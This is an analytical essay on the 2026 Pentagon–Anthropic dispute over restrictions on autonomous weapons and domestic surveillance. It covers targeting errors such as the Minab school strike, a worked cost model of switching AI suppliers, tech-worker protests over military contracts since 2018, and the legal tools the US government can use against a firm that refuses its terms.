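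But a country with better models can still make poorer use of them. The official who worked twelve times faster at home told Vincent that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gave staff no way to connect their own software to the models, build agents or use the models inside their email. A Chinese officer might get more out of an older model that worked inside his ordinary software. For office work, at least, the department probably had more to gain from fixing these problems than from removing two restrictions from Anthropic's usage policy.

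### Errors and the school in Minab

Faster planning is useful only if the targets are right. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and they measure object recognition in images, not the work of a language model such as Claude. They still show that averages can mislead, since an enemy can choose to attack in fog. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because soldiers camouflage them.

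On the first day of the Iran campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the number at 182, including 168 children, according to the California broadcaster KEYT.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so it is still unclear how far AI was to blame. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, in which officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role in that account, since only one of the four causes involves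 AI, and relying on it too much is a human mistake.

Semafor's sources blamed people. The military believed the site was an Iranian naval base, although newer satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Staff also missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. One official told KEYT that the failures went back years.

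These accounts are compatible, because the wrong information was in the files long before the war and a faster process gave people less time to question it. American forces have also made such mistakes without this kind of help. An essay in Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A single disaster therefore cannot show that AI makes errors more frequent. To find out, the department would have to compare the rates of mistaken strikes with and without it. But even if the error rate stays the same, more people will be killed by mistake if planners approve more strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building, an army that carries out 1,000 strikes a day will hit the wrong building about once a day.

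AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts think software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

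Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would probably have made no difference to the strike on the school in Minab. It covered weapons that attack with no human decision, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike. The restriction addresses a danger that may become serious later, but the errors that have already killed people arose in work that Anthropic permits.

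### Whether the military needed Anthropic

When Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors, none of them had a language model in working use on its classified networks. Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders were calling small AI start-ups in April. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. By October, Sankar was saying that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations, and that the military now used models from those three companies as well as open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Hegseth's remark was therefore premature in February but looked much more accurate by the autumn.

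Some users may have gained from the change. Emil Michael told reporters in September that troops who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". But both Michael and Sankar had reasons to describe the transition as easy. Michael had led the failed negotiations, and Sankar told his interviewer that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. The department could settle the matter by giving the old and new models the same tasks and publishing the results.

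The government's conduct suggests that some of Anthropic's products were harder to replace. On April 7, a month after the designation, the company announced that it would use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The District Court also cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Mythos. Whether or not this inconsistency matters in court, it is evidence that some officials thought Mythos could do things its competitors could not. Officials still disagreed about the company in September, when Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned".

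The department threatened to call Anthropic a security risk and also to treat its product as essential to security. Amodei complained in February that these threats were "inherently contradictory", according to Ford (2026), in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*. Both can be true, since a country can depend on a supplier it has good reason not to trust, as Germany did with Russian gas in early 2022. But the threats imply different views of how easily the military could manage without Claude. If replacements are available soon, excluding a supplier is sensible but compelling it to deliver is not.

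### What the two restrictions cost

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the military wanted neither of the uses Anthropic barred. If that was the whole truth, Anthropic's restrictions blocked nothing the military planned to do, and the military gave up a supplier it had praised to gain permissions it did not intend to use.

Plans can change, however. The department wants $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in a single year, so it may soon want weapons that Anthropic's restriction would exclude, and its own directive does not rule them out. Officials also reportedly insisted during the talks on being able to analyse bulk data about Americans. They therefore probably rejected the restrictions to keep these options open, which is a legitimate reason but a weaker one than an urgent need.

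Parnell also warned that Anthropic might jeopardize "critical military operations". Officials confirmed that one exchange with the company had concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles. Such a missile can cross the Pacific in about half an hour, so the military would not want to spend any of that time asking a supplier for an exception. But Anthropic objected only to weapons that remove humans from the decision entirely. An operator can supervise a missile defence system and stop it, so the restriction should not have applied. If the two sides read it differently, they could have added a sentence to the contract exempting missile defence.

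The courts have not measured how much useful work the military lost because of the restrictions. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny. When the same court declined in April to suspend the designation, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News (2026) reported. Neither ruling depended on an estimate of that loss. The District Court noted that the restrictions had applied for two years while officials consistently praised Anthropic, which suggests that the loss up to then was small.

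A limit can also protect the military from its own mistakes. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, a commander loses little when the limit forbids that. The commander could also discover the unreliability through thorough testing, so a limit is most useful when the military tests badly or is in a hurry. The department's January memorandum gives some reason to expect hurry, because in it Hegseth ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

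### Comparing the gain with the harm

Wolfers pointed out that people often value security for the sake of something else. They want their country to stay independent partly because independence protects their liberty. A programme that profiled millions of Americans might catch some foreign spies, but it would also reduce the liberty that catching spies is supposed to protect. The government therefore cannot justify such a programme just by showing it would improve security.

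When the military bombs foreign targets, planning faster with AI may shorten the war and save the lives of American troops, who would otherwise face missiles that their own side had not yet found. The United States has to weigh these benefits against the people it kills by mistake and the damage to its reputation. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Rivals may also respond by building similar systems, and this security dilemma would cancel some of the gain.

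How much harm military AI does depends on much besides the model. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had made deep cuts to its civilian-protection office before the Minab strike. With more staff to check targets, the same software might have done less damage. Officials who cite AI's speed as a benefit should therefore also count the cost of the staff needed to use it safely.

Most work on GenAI.mil passes this comparison easily. If a model summarises a meeting badly, someone can correct the summary, and nobody dies. But an "any lawful use" contract covers meeting notes, target lists and bulk data on citizens in one agreement, and a strong case for the first does not justify the other two. The department could make a much better argument by defending each contested use separately, with evidence.

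### A worked example

An invented example can compare the work lost to a supplier's restrictions with the work lost by changing supplier. Suppose the military's current model does 100 units of useful work a month, and a replacement would take six months to set up and then do 85 units a month for the next six. If the military stops using the current model at once, only 40 units a month get done during set-up. It could instead use the current model until the replacement is ready, or keep the current supplier all year and accept limits that bar 1% of the work.

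| Choice | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Total for the year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model with no limits | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | None |
| Stop at once and set up the replacement | 240 | 510 | 750 | 450 (37.5%) |
| Use the old model until the replacement is ready | 600 | 510 | 1,110 | 90 (7.5%) |
| Keep the old supplier and its limits | 594 | 594 | 1,188 | 12 (1%) |

On these numbers, accepting the limits is by far the cheapest choice if the supplier will not drop them. An abrupt break costs five times as much as a gradual one, which helps explain why Trump gave the Department of War six months to phase out Claude. The Treasury and other agencies that cut off access within a week came closer to an abrupt break, although they may have had less work that depended on Claude.

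The result depends heavily on how good the replacement is. If the new model did 110 units a month instead of 85, a gradual switch would produce 1,260 units in the year, 60 more than keeping the old model with no limits. Based on Michael's account of what Maven's users prefer, the real figure would be above 100 a month. If he is right, the department gained from switching, whatever one thinks of the restrictions.

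### If the barred uses are the decisive ones

The government can reply that the example treats every unit of work as equally important, when the 1% that the supplier bars may matter most. A country won't lose a war because a model failed to summarise a meeting, but it might if its drones stop working when the enemy jams their radio links.

Suppose each barred unit is worth *w* ordinary ones, so that keeping the old supplier and its limits loses the equivalent of 12*w* ordinary units in the year. A gradual switch is then better than keeping the limits only when *w* is above about 17, and an abrupt one only when *w* is above about 59. Comparing 12*w* with just the 90 units lost in a gradual switch and the 450 lost in an abrupt one would give thresholds of 7.5 and 37.5, which are much too low because switching also loses some of the important work. In a gradual switch, the old model's limits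 apply until the replacement is ready, and the weaker replacement then does only 85% of the important work. In an abrupt switch, only 40% of it gets done during set-up. Even 17 is a high value for routine analysis, but an official who expects a war over Taiwan could reasonably think that autonomous weapons reach it.

A supplier's limits may also grow, as the government's lawyer warned the D.C. Circuit. If the supplier came to bar 10% of the work, the department would lose 120 units a year by keeping that supplier, even if all the work were equally important. That is more than the 90 lost in a gradual switch. The department would have to judge how likely this was, given that Anthropic's list of limits had shrunk during the negotiations.

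The reply has a weakness, because failure at a decisive task can be disastrous. Suppose a barred task is worth 20 units if the model succeeds and does 20 units of harm if it fails. A model that succeeds 60% of the time gains 12 units on average and loses 8, for a net gain of only 4. At a success rate of 30%, it has an average net loss of 8 units, and the military would do better not to use it for the task. The department therefore needs more evidence of reliability for more important barred uses before it can count them as a benefit.

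The military could also keep the old supplier for the permitted work and buy only the barred work from someone else, an option not shown in the table. If *w* is 20 and the second supplier also needs six months to set up, the military loses 138 units in the first year, compared with 227 for a complete but gradual switch and 240 for keeping the old supplier alone. Planners would have to know in advance which model may do which task, but Michael himself recommends using several models, because they "have different attributes depending on the mission".

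The importance of autonomous weapons or bulk data could therefore justify hiring another company for that work, but it would not by itself justify excluding Anthropic from everything else. To justify that exclusion, the department needs evidence that it cannot trust Anthropic's models even with work that both sides agree is allowed.

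## What has decided which military contracts firms accept

Companies rarely publish their full reasons for accepting or refusing military work, so outsiders have to compare the companies' statements with their actions. Five cases since 2018 are useful for this, three at Google and one each at Microsoft and OpenAI. Employees objected in all five, but the company gave up the contract in only one.

### Google and Project Maven

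In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven system that the military now uses to plan strikes. Google's software flagged objects in drone footage for analysts to examine, and the company called this work "non-offensive". The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal its role by working through a contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played down the deal, saying it was worth $9 million, although the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

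The press revealed Google's Maven contract with the Pentagon in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. Firstpost reports 4,600 signatures and 13 resignations. On June 1 Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019, with "no follow-on to Maven". People at the meeting said she told them the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). That is a business reason, and it doesn't imply that she agreed with the protesters about drones.

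A week later Google published its *AI Principles*, which listed objectives for its AI and some uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Google could have argued that Maven complied with the principles, since software that labels objects in a video is not itself a weapon.

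The principles did affect at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also admitted it lacked some required security certifications, so it may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win.

The protest led Google to leave Maven, but the programme continued. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The protest also damaged Google's reputation at the Pentagon for years. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, the researcher who campaigned against Google's 2026 deal, quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2026. The report said some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 and might do so again.

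### Microsoft's army headsets

In November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which projects digital images over the wearer's view, for combat. The following February, more than 100 employees signed an open letter asking the company to cancel the contract. They wrote that they had not taken their jobs to develop weapons.

Within days Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Employees who objected to a military project could still ask to move to other work, as Brad Smith, the company's president, had said in October 2018. Nadella's argument was that elected governments should decide, but Microsoft has not always followed it. In 2025 it withdrew some services from Israel's defence ministry, although Israel's government is also elected.

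Microsoft rejected its employees' request to give up the contract, and in 2021 the army agreed to buy production headsets for up to $21.9 billion over ten years. But the headsets gave some soldiers headaches and nausea in tests, and in 2025 Microsoft lost the programme to Anduril because of problems with the product.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the world had become "a much more dangerous place". He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the main one had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh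 its risk of harm.

Turner answers that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. His criticism is fair, because under the 2018 rules employees and customers could know beforehand that Google would turn down a weapons contract, whereas a promise to weigh benefits against harms leaves managers free to decide each time.

No single contract explains why Google dropped the pledge. It had already returned to large-scale defence work in December 2022, when it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Five months after dropping the pledge, it won one of the four AI contracts worth up to $200 million. Staff did not get a chance to stop the change either. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had asked the company in May 2024 to end its military contracts, but it did not.

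Geoffrey Hinton, the AI scientist who left Google in 2023, guessed that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. The announcement came two weeks after Trump took office, which fits his guess, but Google's growing defence business is an equally good explanation.

### OpenAI signs, then renegotiates

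In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total later approached 1,000.

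The letter accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". But the strategy could have worked even if they had known. If OpenAI had been certain that Google would refuse, it would have had even more to gain by signing, because it would have been the only one of the three leading laboratories available to the Pentagon. To hold out together, the companies needed a binding agreement, which competition law restricts.

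OpenAI signed on February 27, saying that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" and that OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the laboratories. The speed of the deal makes the second reason hard to fully accept. Once OpenAI signed, the department had much less need to compromise with Anthropic. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School says the companies could have "closed ranks" but let the administration play them off against one another.

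The deal provoked an immediate reaction. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he did not think it "was worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". Protesters chalked criticism on the pavement outside the San Francisco office, and many users switched to Claude.

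By March 3 Sam Altman had told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal. He called the episode a "good learning experience", according to Axios. OpenAI kept the contract but negotiated the extra wording on surveillance. The protest therefore brought a change within days, though both staff and customers had protested and nobody outside the company can tell which group mattered more. The change was also easy to make because OpenAI did not have to give up any business.

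### Google signs in April 2026

In a letter on April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the organizers thought nobody could enforce it on a closed network. The employees also warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world", as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports.

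Google signed the same day. Turner says Google never announced the deal to its staff and that he learned of it late at night from a group chat. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, and Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan.

Some people left, including Turner. A Google director who resigned in June said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned in October, a few weeks before his colleague Sofia Liguori. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings, according to a Chinese summary (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Google, which has not withdrawn from the agreement, replied that it reviews all government contracts through the same process and checks them against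 its AI principles.

| Case | Contract value | Size of protest | Firm's stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | $9 million at first; Google expected $250 million a year | 4,000 to 4,600 signatures; 12 or 13 resignations | The backlash had been bad for the company | Google let the contract end and published its AI principles |
| Microsoft, army headsets (2019) | $479 million | More than 100 signatures | It would not withhold technology from elected institutions | Microsoft kept the contract |
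| Google, weapons pledge (February 2025) | No single contract; one worth up to $200 million followed in July | Nearly 200 DeepMind staff had signed a letter in 2024 | The world is more dangerous, and democracies should lead in AI | Google dropped the pledge |
| OpenAI, classified networks (February 2026) | Not public; its 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million | Over 40 OpenAI signatures by the eve of the deal; nearly 1,000 later, with Google's staff | The military needs strong models, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute | OpenAI signed, then added limits on surveillance |
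| Google, classified networks (April 2026) | Not public; its 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million | More than 600 signatures, later about 1,000; several resignations | It is proud to work with the US military | Google signed and kept the agreement |

### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in April 2026

By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's term, so Google could tell its staff that it was only doing what its competitors did. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the military whatever Google did. But Google had willing rivals in 2018 too, and it still dropped Maven. The decisions differed because the choice that made Google stand out had changed. In 2018 the press singled it out for working on drones, but in 2026 it would have stood out, alongside Anthropic, by refusing.

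Another explanation is that staff have lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs and cost-cutting have made it harder for workers to organize. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, about 6% of its workforce. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) supports her view, as it attributed the success of the earlier protests to a shared culture and high demand for scarce AI specialists.

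The very best researchers are still in demand, though. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might listen to a few people it could not replace. He put most of his hopes in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean left that summer to found a start-up, and has said that Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and his co-founders. So Dean had bargaining power in 2026, but there is no public sign that he used it against the Pentagon deal. Layoffs may explain why Google could ignore a petition, but not why the people it most wanted to keep didn't force it to reconsider the deal.

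Google also made it harder for employees to reach one another. Laura Nolan says that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. A DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that some colleagues had not heard of the April letter. Some forums stayed open, however. Turner's post against the Pentagon's terms in a DeepMind discussion channel drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he then collected about 250 signatures for a petition to Dean within a day or two. Staff could still organize inside DeepMind but had trouble reaching the rest of Google.

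The numbers fit this account. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, so 4,000 signatures represented almost 5% of them. In 2026 it had about 190,000, and 600 signatures represented 0.3%. Closed forums and fear of dismissal probably explain some of this fall, but many employees may have approved of the deal or not cared. The protesters also had less time in 2026, when Google signed on the day the letter arrived. In 2018 they had about three months between the first press reports and Greene's announcement.

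A refusal in 2026 also carried a risk that did not exist in 2018, because the government had just declared Anthropic a danger to national security. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats that decision as a sign of how far the administration will go to make technology companies "fall in line". Google was vulnerable because it sells cloud services across the government and was fighting the Justice Department over monopoly claims. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the threat to Anthropic stood, officials could repeat it in every later negotiation with the company.

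This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google has not said it signed out of fear, and it had dropped its weapons pledge a year before anyone threatened Anthropic. It also turned down some military work in 2026 without any known punishment. On February 11 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner quotes. The decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Quietly leaving one project may have been much safer than publicly rejecting the department's standard terms.

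The Microsoft case casts doubt on all these explanations. In 2019 technology firms were hiring eagerly and the government was not punishing companies that refused, yet the employees' letter failed. Staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had also written letters in 2018 against work for police forces or immigration agencies, and none of the three cancelled the work in response. Maven was therefore the exception, and its circumstances were unusual. The contract was small, Google had concealed it, an unusually large share of the staff objected, and the company had no established military business to protect.

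By April 2026 Google's managers had spent more than three years rebuilding its military business, and they had removed the one written rule that protesters could have held them to. This change of strategy is probably the main reason for Google's decision, since it came before the rivals' agreements and before the punishment of Anthropic. That punishment then gave Google more to lose by changing course.

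Publicity probably mattered as well. In a 2008 study of boycotts of American companies, the sociologist Brayden King found that targets were more likely to give way when a boycott got a lot of press coverage. OpenAI renegotiated its deal after it drew intense coverage and sent customers to a competitor. Google's deal drew much less coverage. Google has given way to its staff when no contract was at stake. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Liguori helped to force the company to retreat in November 2026 over the clause that barred former employees from criticizing it.

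### Telling ethics from commercial interest

Executives usually say they act on principle, whether they accept or refuse a contract. This claim is easier to believe if the principle costs the firm money, if the firm keeps to it when dropping it would be more profitable, and if the firm applies it to every customer. A firm that lacks these signs may still be sincere, since a principle can happen to be profitable, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

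The AI contracts themselves are too small a share of the firms' revenue to reveal much. If each firm had received the full $200 million in a single year, it would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its February 2026 rate of $14 billion a year, at most 1% of OpenAI's at its end-of-2025 rate of more than $20 billion a year, and 0.05% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of just over $400 billion. Even the $250 million a year that Google expected from Maven was under 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. The firms had far more at stake in their later government contracts and in their sales to other companies that work for the government.

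Anthropic's refusal put that larger business at risk, because many of its customers are military contractors and Hegseth had forbidden such contractors to deal with it. In March, Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could reduce its revenue that year by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. The company had an interest in making the damage sound large. Its revenue still more than tripled between February and May, though it might have grown even faster without the designation.

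The company also gained from the dispute. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time, ahead of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. The publicity was valuable, but most people who download such an app use it free, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. The refusal may also have helped with recruitment. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and they are the kind of people it wants to hire. But goodwill is only weak evidence of hiring. Turner, for example, left Google over its deal and says he did not approach any competing laboratory.

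Amodei's refusal is the best evidence in any of these cases that a principle outweighed money. A sceptic could conclude that he gained good publicity at little cost, but he could not have counted on the downloads when he had to decide on February 26. He already knew about the government's threats, so he could expect that refusing might lose the company a lot of money.

Anthropic also kept its two restrictions when dropping them would have been profitable. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept its contract on terms that OpenAI considered safe. But Anthropic gave up its other restrictions on the department during the talks. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, it also dropped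 a binding promise to pause developing its models if it could not meet certain safety standards.

The company has a mixed record on treating customers alike. It had already made an exception for an important customer by giving the department a looser usage policy. It made no exception to its two red lines, though the one on surveillance protects only Americans.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to distinguish from commercial interest. It removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, as demand for such work was growing. It says it held back from classified networks until its safeguards were ready, which probably lost it some business, since Anthropic got there first. It also says it would not remove key technical safeguards to improve a model's performance on national security work. But it added the explicit limit on purchased data only when it was losing users over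 the original deal. Its rule against serving the department's intelligence agencies would end if it signed a separate agreement with them.

Google gave up money when it left Maven, but Greene said it left because the backlash was hurting the company. The weapons pledge that followed was more than a gesture, since it lasted more than six years, including several in which the Pentagon was spending heavily on cloud computing. Google dropped it once military demand for AI had grown. If the leaked documents on Nimbus are accurate, Google has also applied its standards unevenly, because it accepted Israel's terms in place of its own.

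The drone contest is better evidence of scruples at Google than Maven is. The company gave up a chance at prize money and concealed its ethical reason, so it can't have been seeking good publicity. Yet two months later it agreed to let the military use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", which could include drone swarms. Turner points out that Google's reviewers can weigh benefits against harms only if they know the use. They could reject the drone contest because it was a separate project with a stated aim, but under the new agreement the military does not have to tell Google what it uses Gemini for.

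## What a government may do to a firm that refuses its terms

Google quietly left the Pentagon's drone contest in February 2026 without any known punishment, but Anthropic's public refusal that month led to a government-wide ban on its products. A government that cannot get the terms it wants can buy from someone else, keep the firm's products out of its own systems, forbid its contractors to use them, or force the firm to supply them. Hardly anyone objects to the government buying elsewhere. Two federal courts disagreed in 2026 about how far the government may exclude a firm. The government also threatened that year to force a firm to supply its products, but did not try to do so.

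### Buying from someone else

The US government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers and the terms on which it buys, as the Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Amodei accepted this when he offered to help with a handover. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". None of her rulings required it to use Claude.

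The Constitution restricts the government's reasons for dropping a supplier. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a county in Kansas ended its contract with a rubbish collector who had criticized its board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from losing government work for what they say on public matters, although courts must weigh the contractor's interest in free speech against the government's needs as a buyer. The department could stop buying from Anthropic because it wanted different terms, but probably not because it disliked Amodei's essays. When Lin asked at oral argument whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

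### Excluding a firm on security grounds

An agency normally bars a company from contracts for reasons such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, through a procedure called debarment that gives the company a chance to respond. Against Anthropic, the department instead used two laws that Congress wrote for security threats. Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code in 2010, out of concern that suppliers might slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025, before the department used them against Anthropic.

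Under either section, the secretary must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. He may then bar the company from subcontracting as well as from selling directly. In practice, the department can refuse consent to a subcontract or tell a contractor to leave out a particular source, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

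Section 3252 applies only to systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons, and it requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Section 4713 covers information technology more broadly. It normally requires him to warn the supplier and hear its reply before excluding it, but he may delay these steps when the need is urgent. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under Section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

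### Reaching a firm's other customers

A government that excludes a supplier has some reason to restrict its contractors' use of that supplier too. If the department stopped buying Claude but a contractor used it to analyse the same intelligence, little would change. The government told Lin that its ordinary procurement powers would not solve this problem. She replied that Emil Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum justifying the designation, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include the ordinary version of Claude, so the government's argument was stronger than she allowed.

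Hegseth's announcement of February 27 went much further by forbidding military contractors any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under it, a carmaker that sold trucks to the army could not have used Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. In court, the government conceded that no statute authorized this ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Yet he never withdrew it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it. Lin pointed out that the department could enforce such a ban quietly, by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

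Contractors had to react before any court ruled. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* observed that Hegseth's decision seemed final, although there was no sign yet that the department had put it into effect. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, according to the District Court. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

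The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), ruling unanimously that the association could sue a New York official whom it accused of pushing insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. Under the ruling, officials may not punish a critic through its business partners when they may not do so directly.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

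Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform it ahead of other orders. The Pentagon uses this power on roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly to get deliveries sooner. Trump used it in 2020 to press General Motors to make ventilators. Anyone who wilfully disobeys such an order can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so an engineer who objected could still resign.

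Whether the president could use the Act to remove safeguards depends on the safeguard. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in its contracts, so dropping them would have required no engineering. The government could argue that the power to make a company accept a contract includes the power to set the terms. Anthropic could cite the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. The two restrictions had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start, so they look like established terms. But the Commerce Department can override these exceptions, and no court appears to have decided whether a usage policy counts as a term of sale.

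The government would have more difficulty with refusals that Anthropic has trained into a model, because the company would have to make a new model. The best precedent for such an order dates from the 1960s, when the government used the Act to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange to a military formula. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses later sued the manufacturers. Two of the companies asked the government to cover their costs, but the Supreme Court turned them down in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). However, the chemical companies already made herbicides, whereas Anthropic could say that it does not make unrestricted models.

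Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment stops the government from forcing it to write a model's principles. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a court ordered it to write new software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts settled the question. The argument is more plausible for Claude than for a phone's lock, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution.

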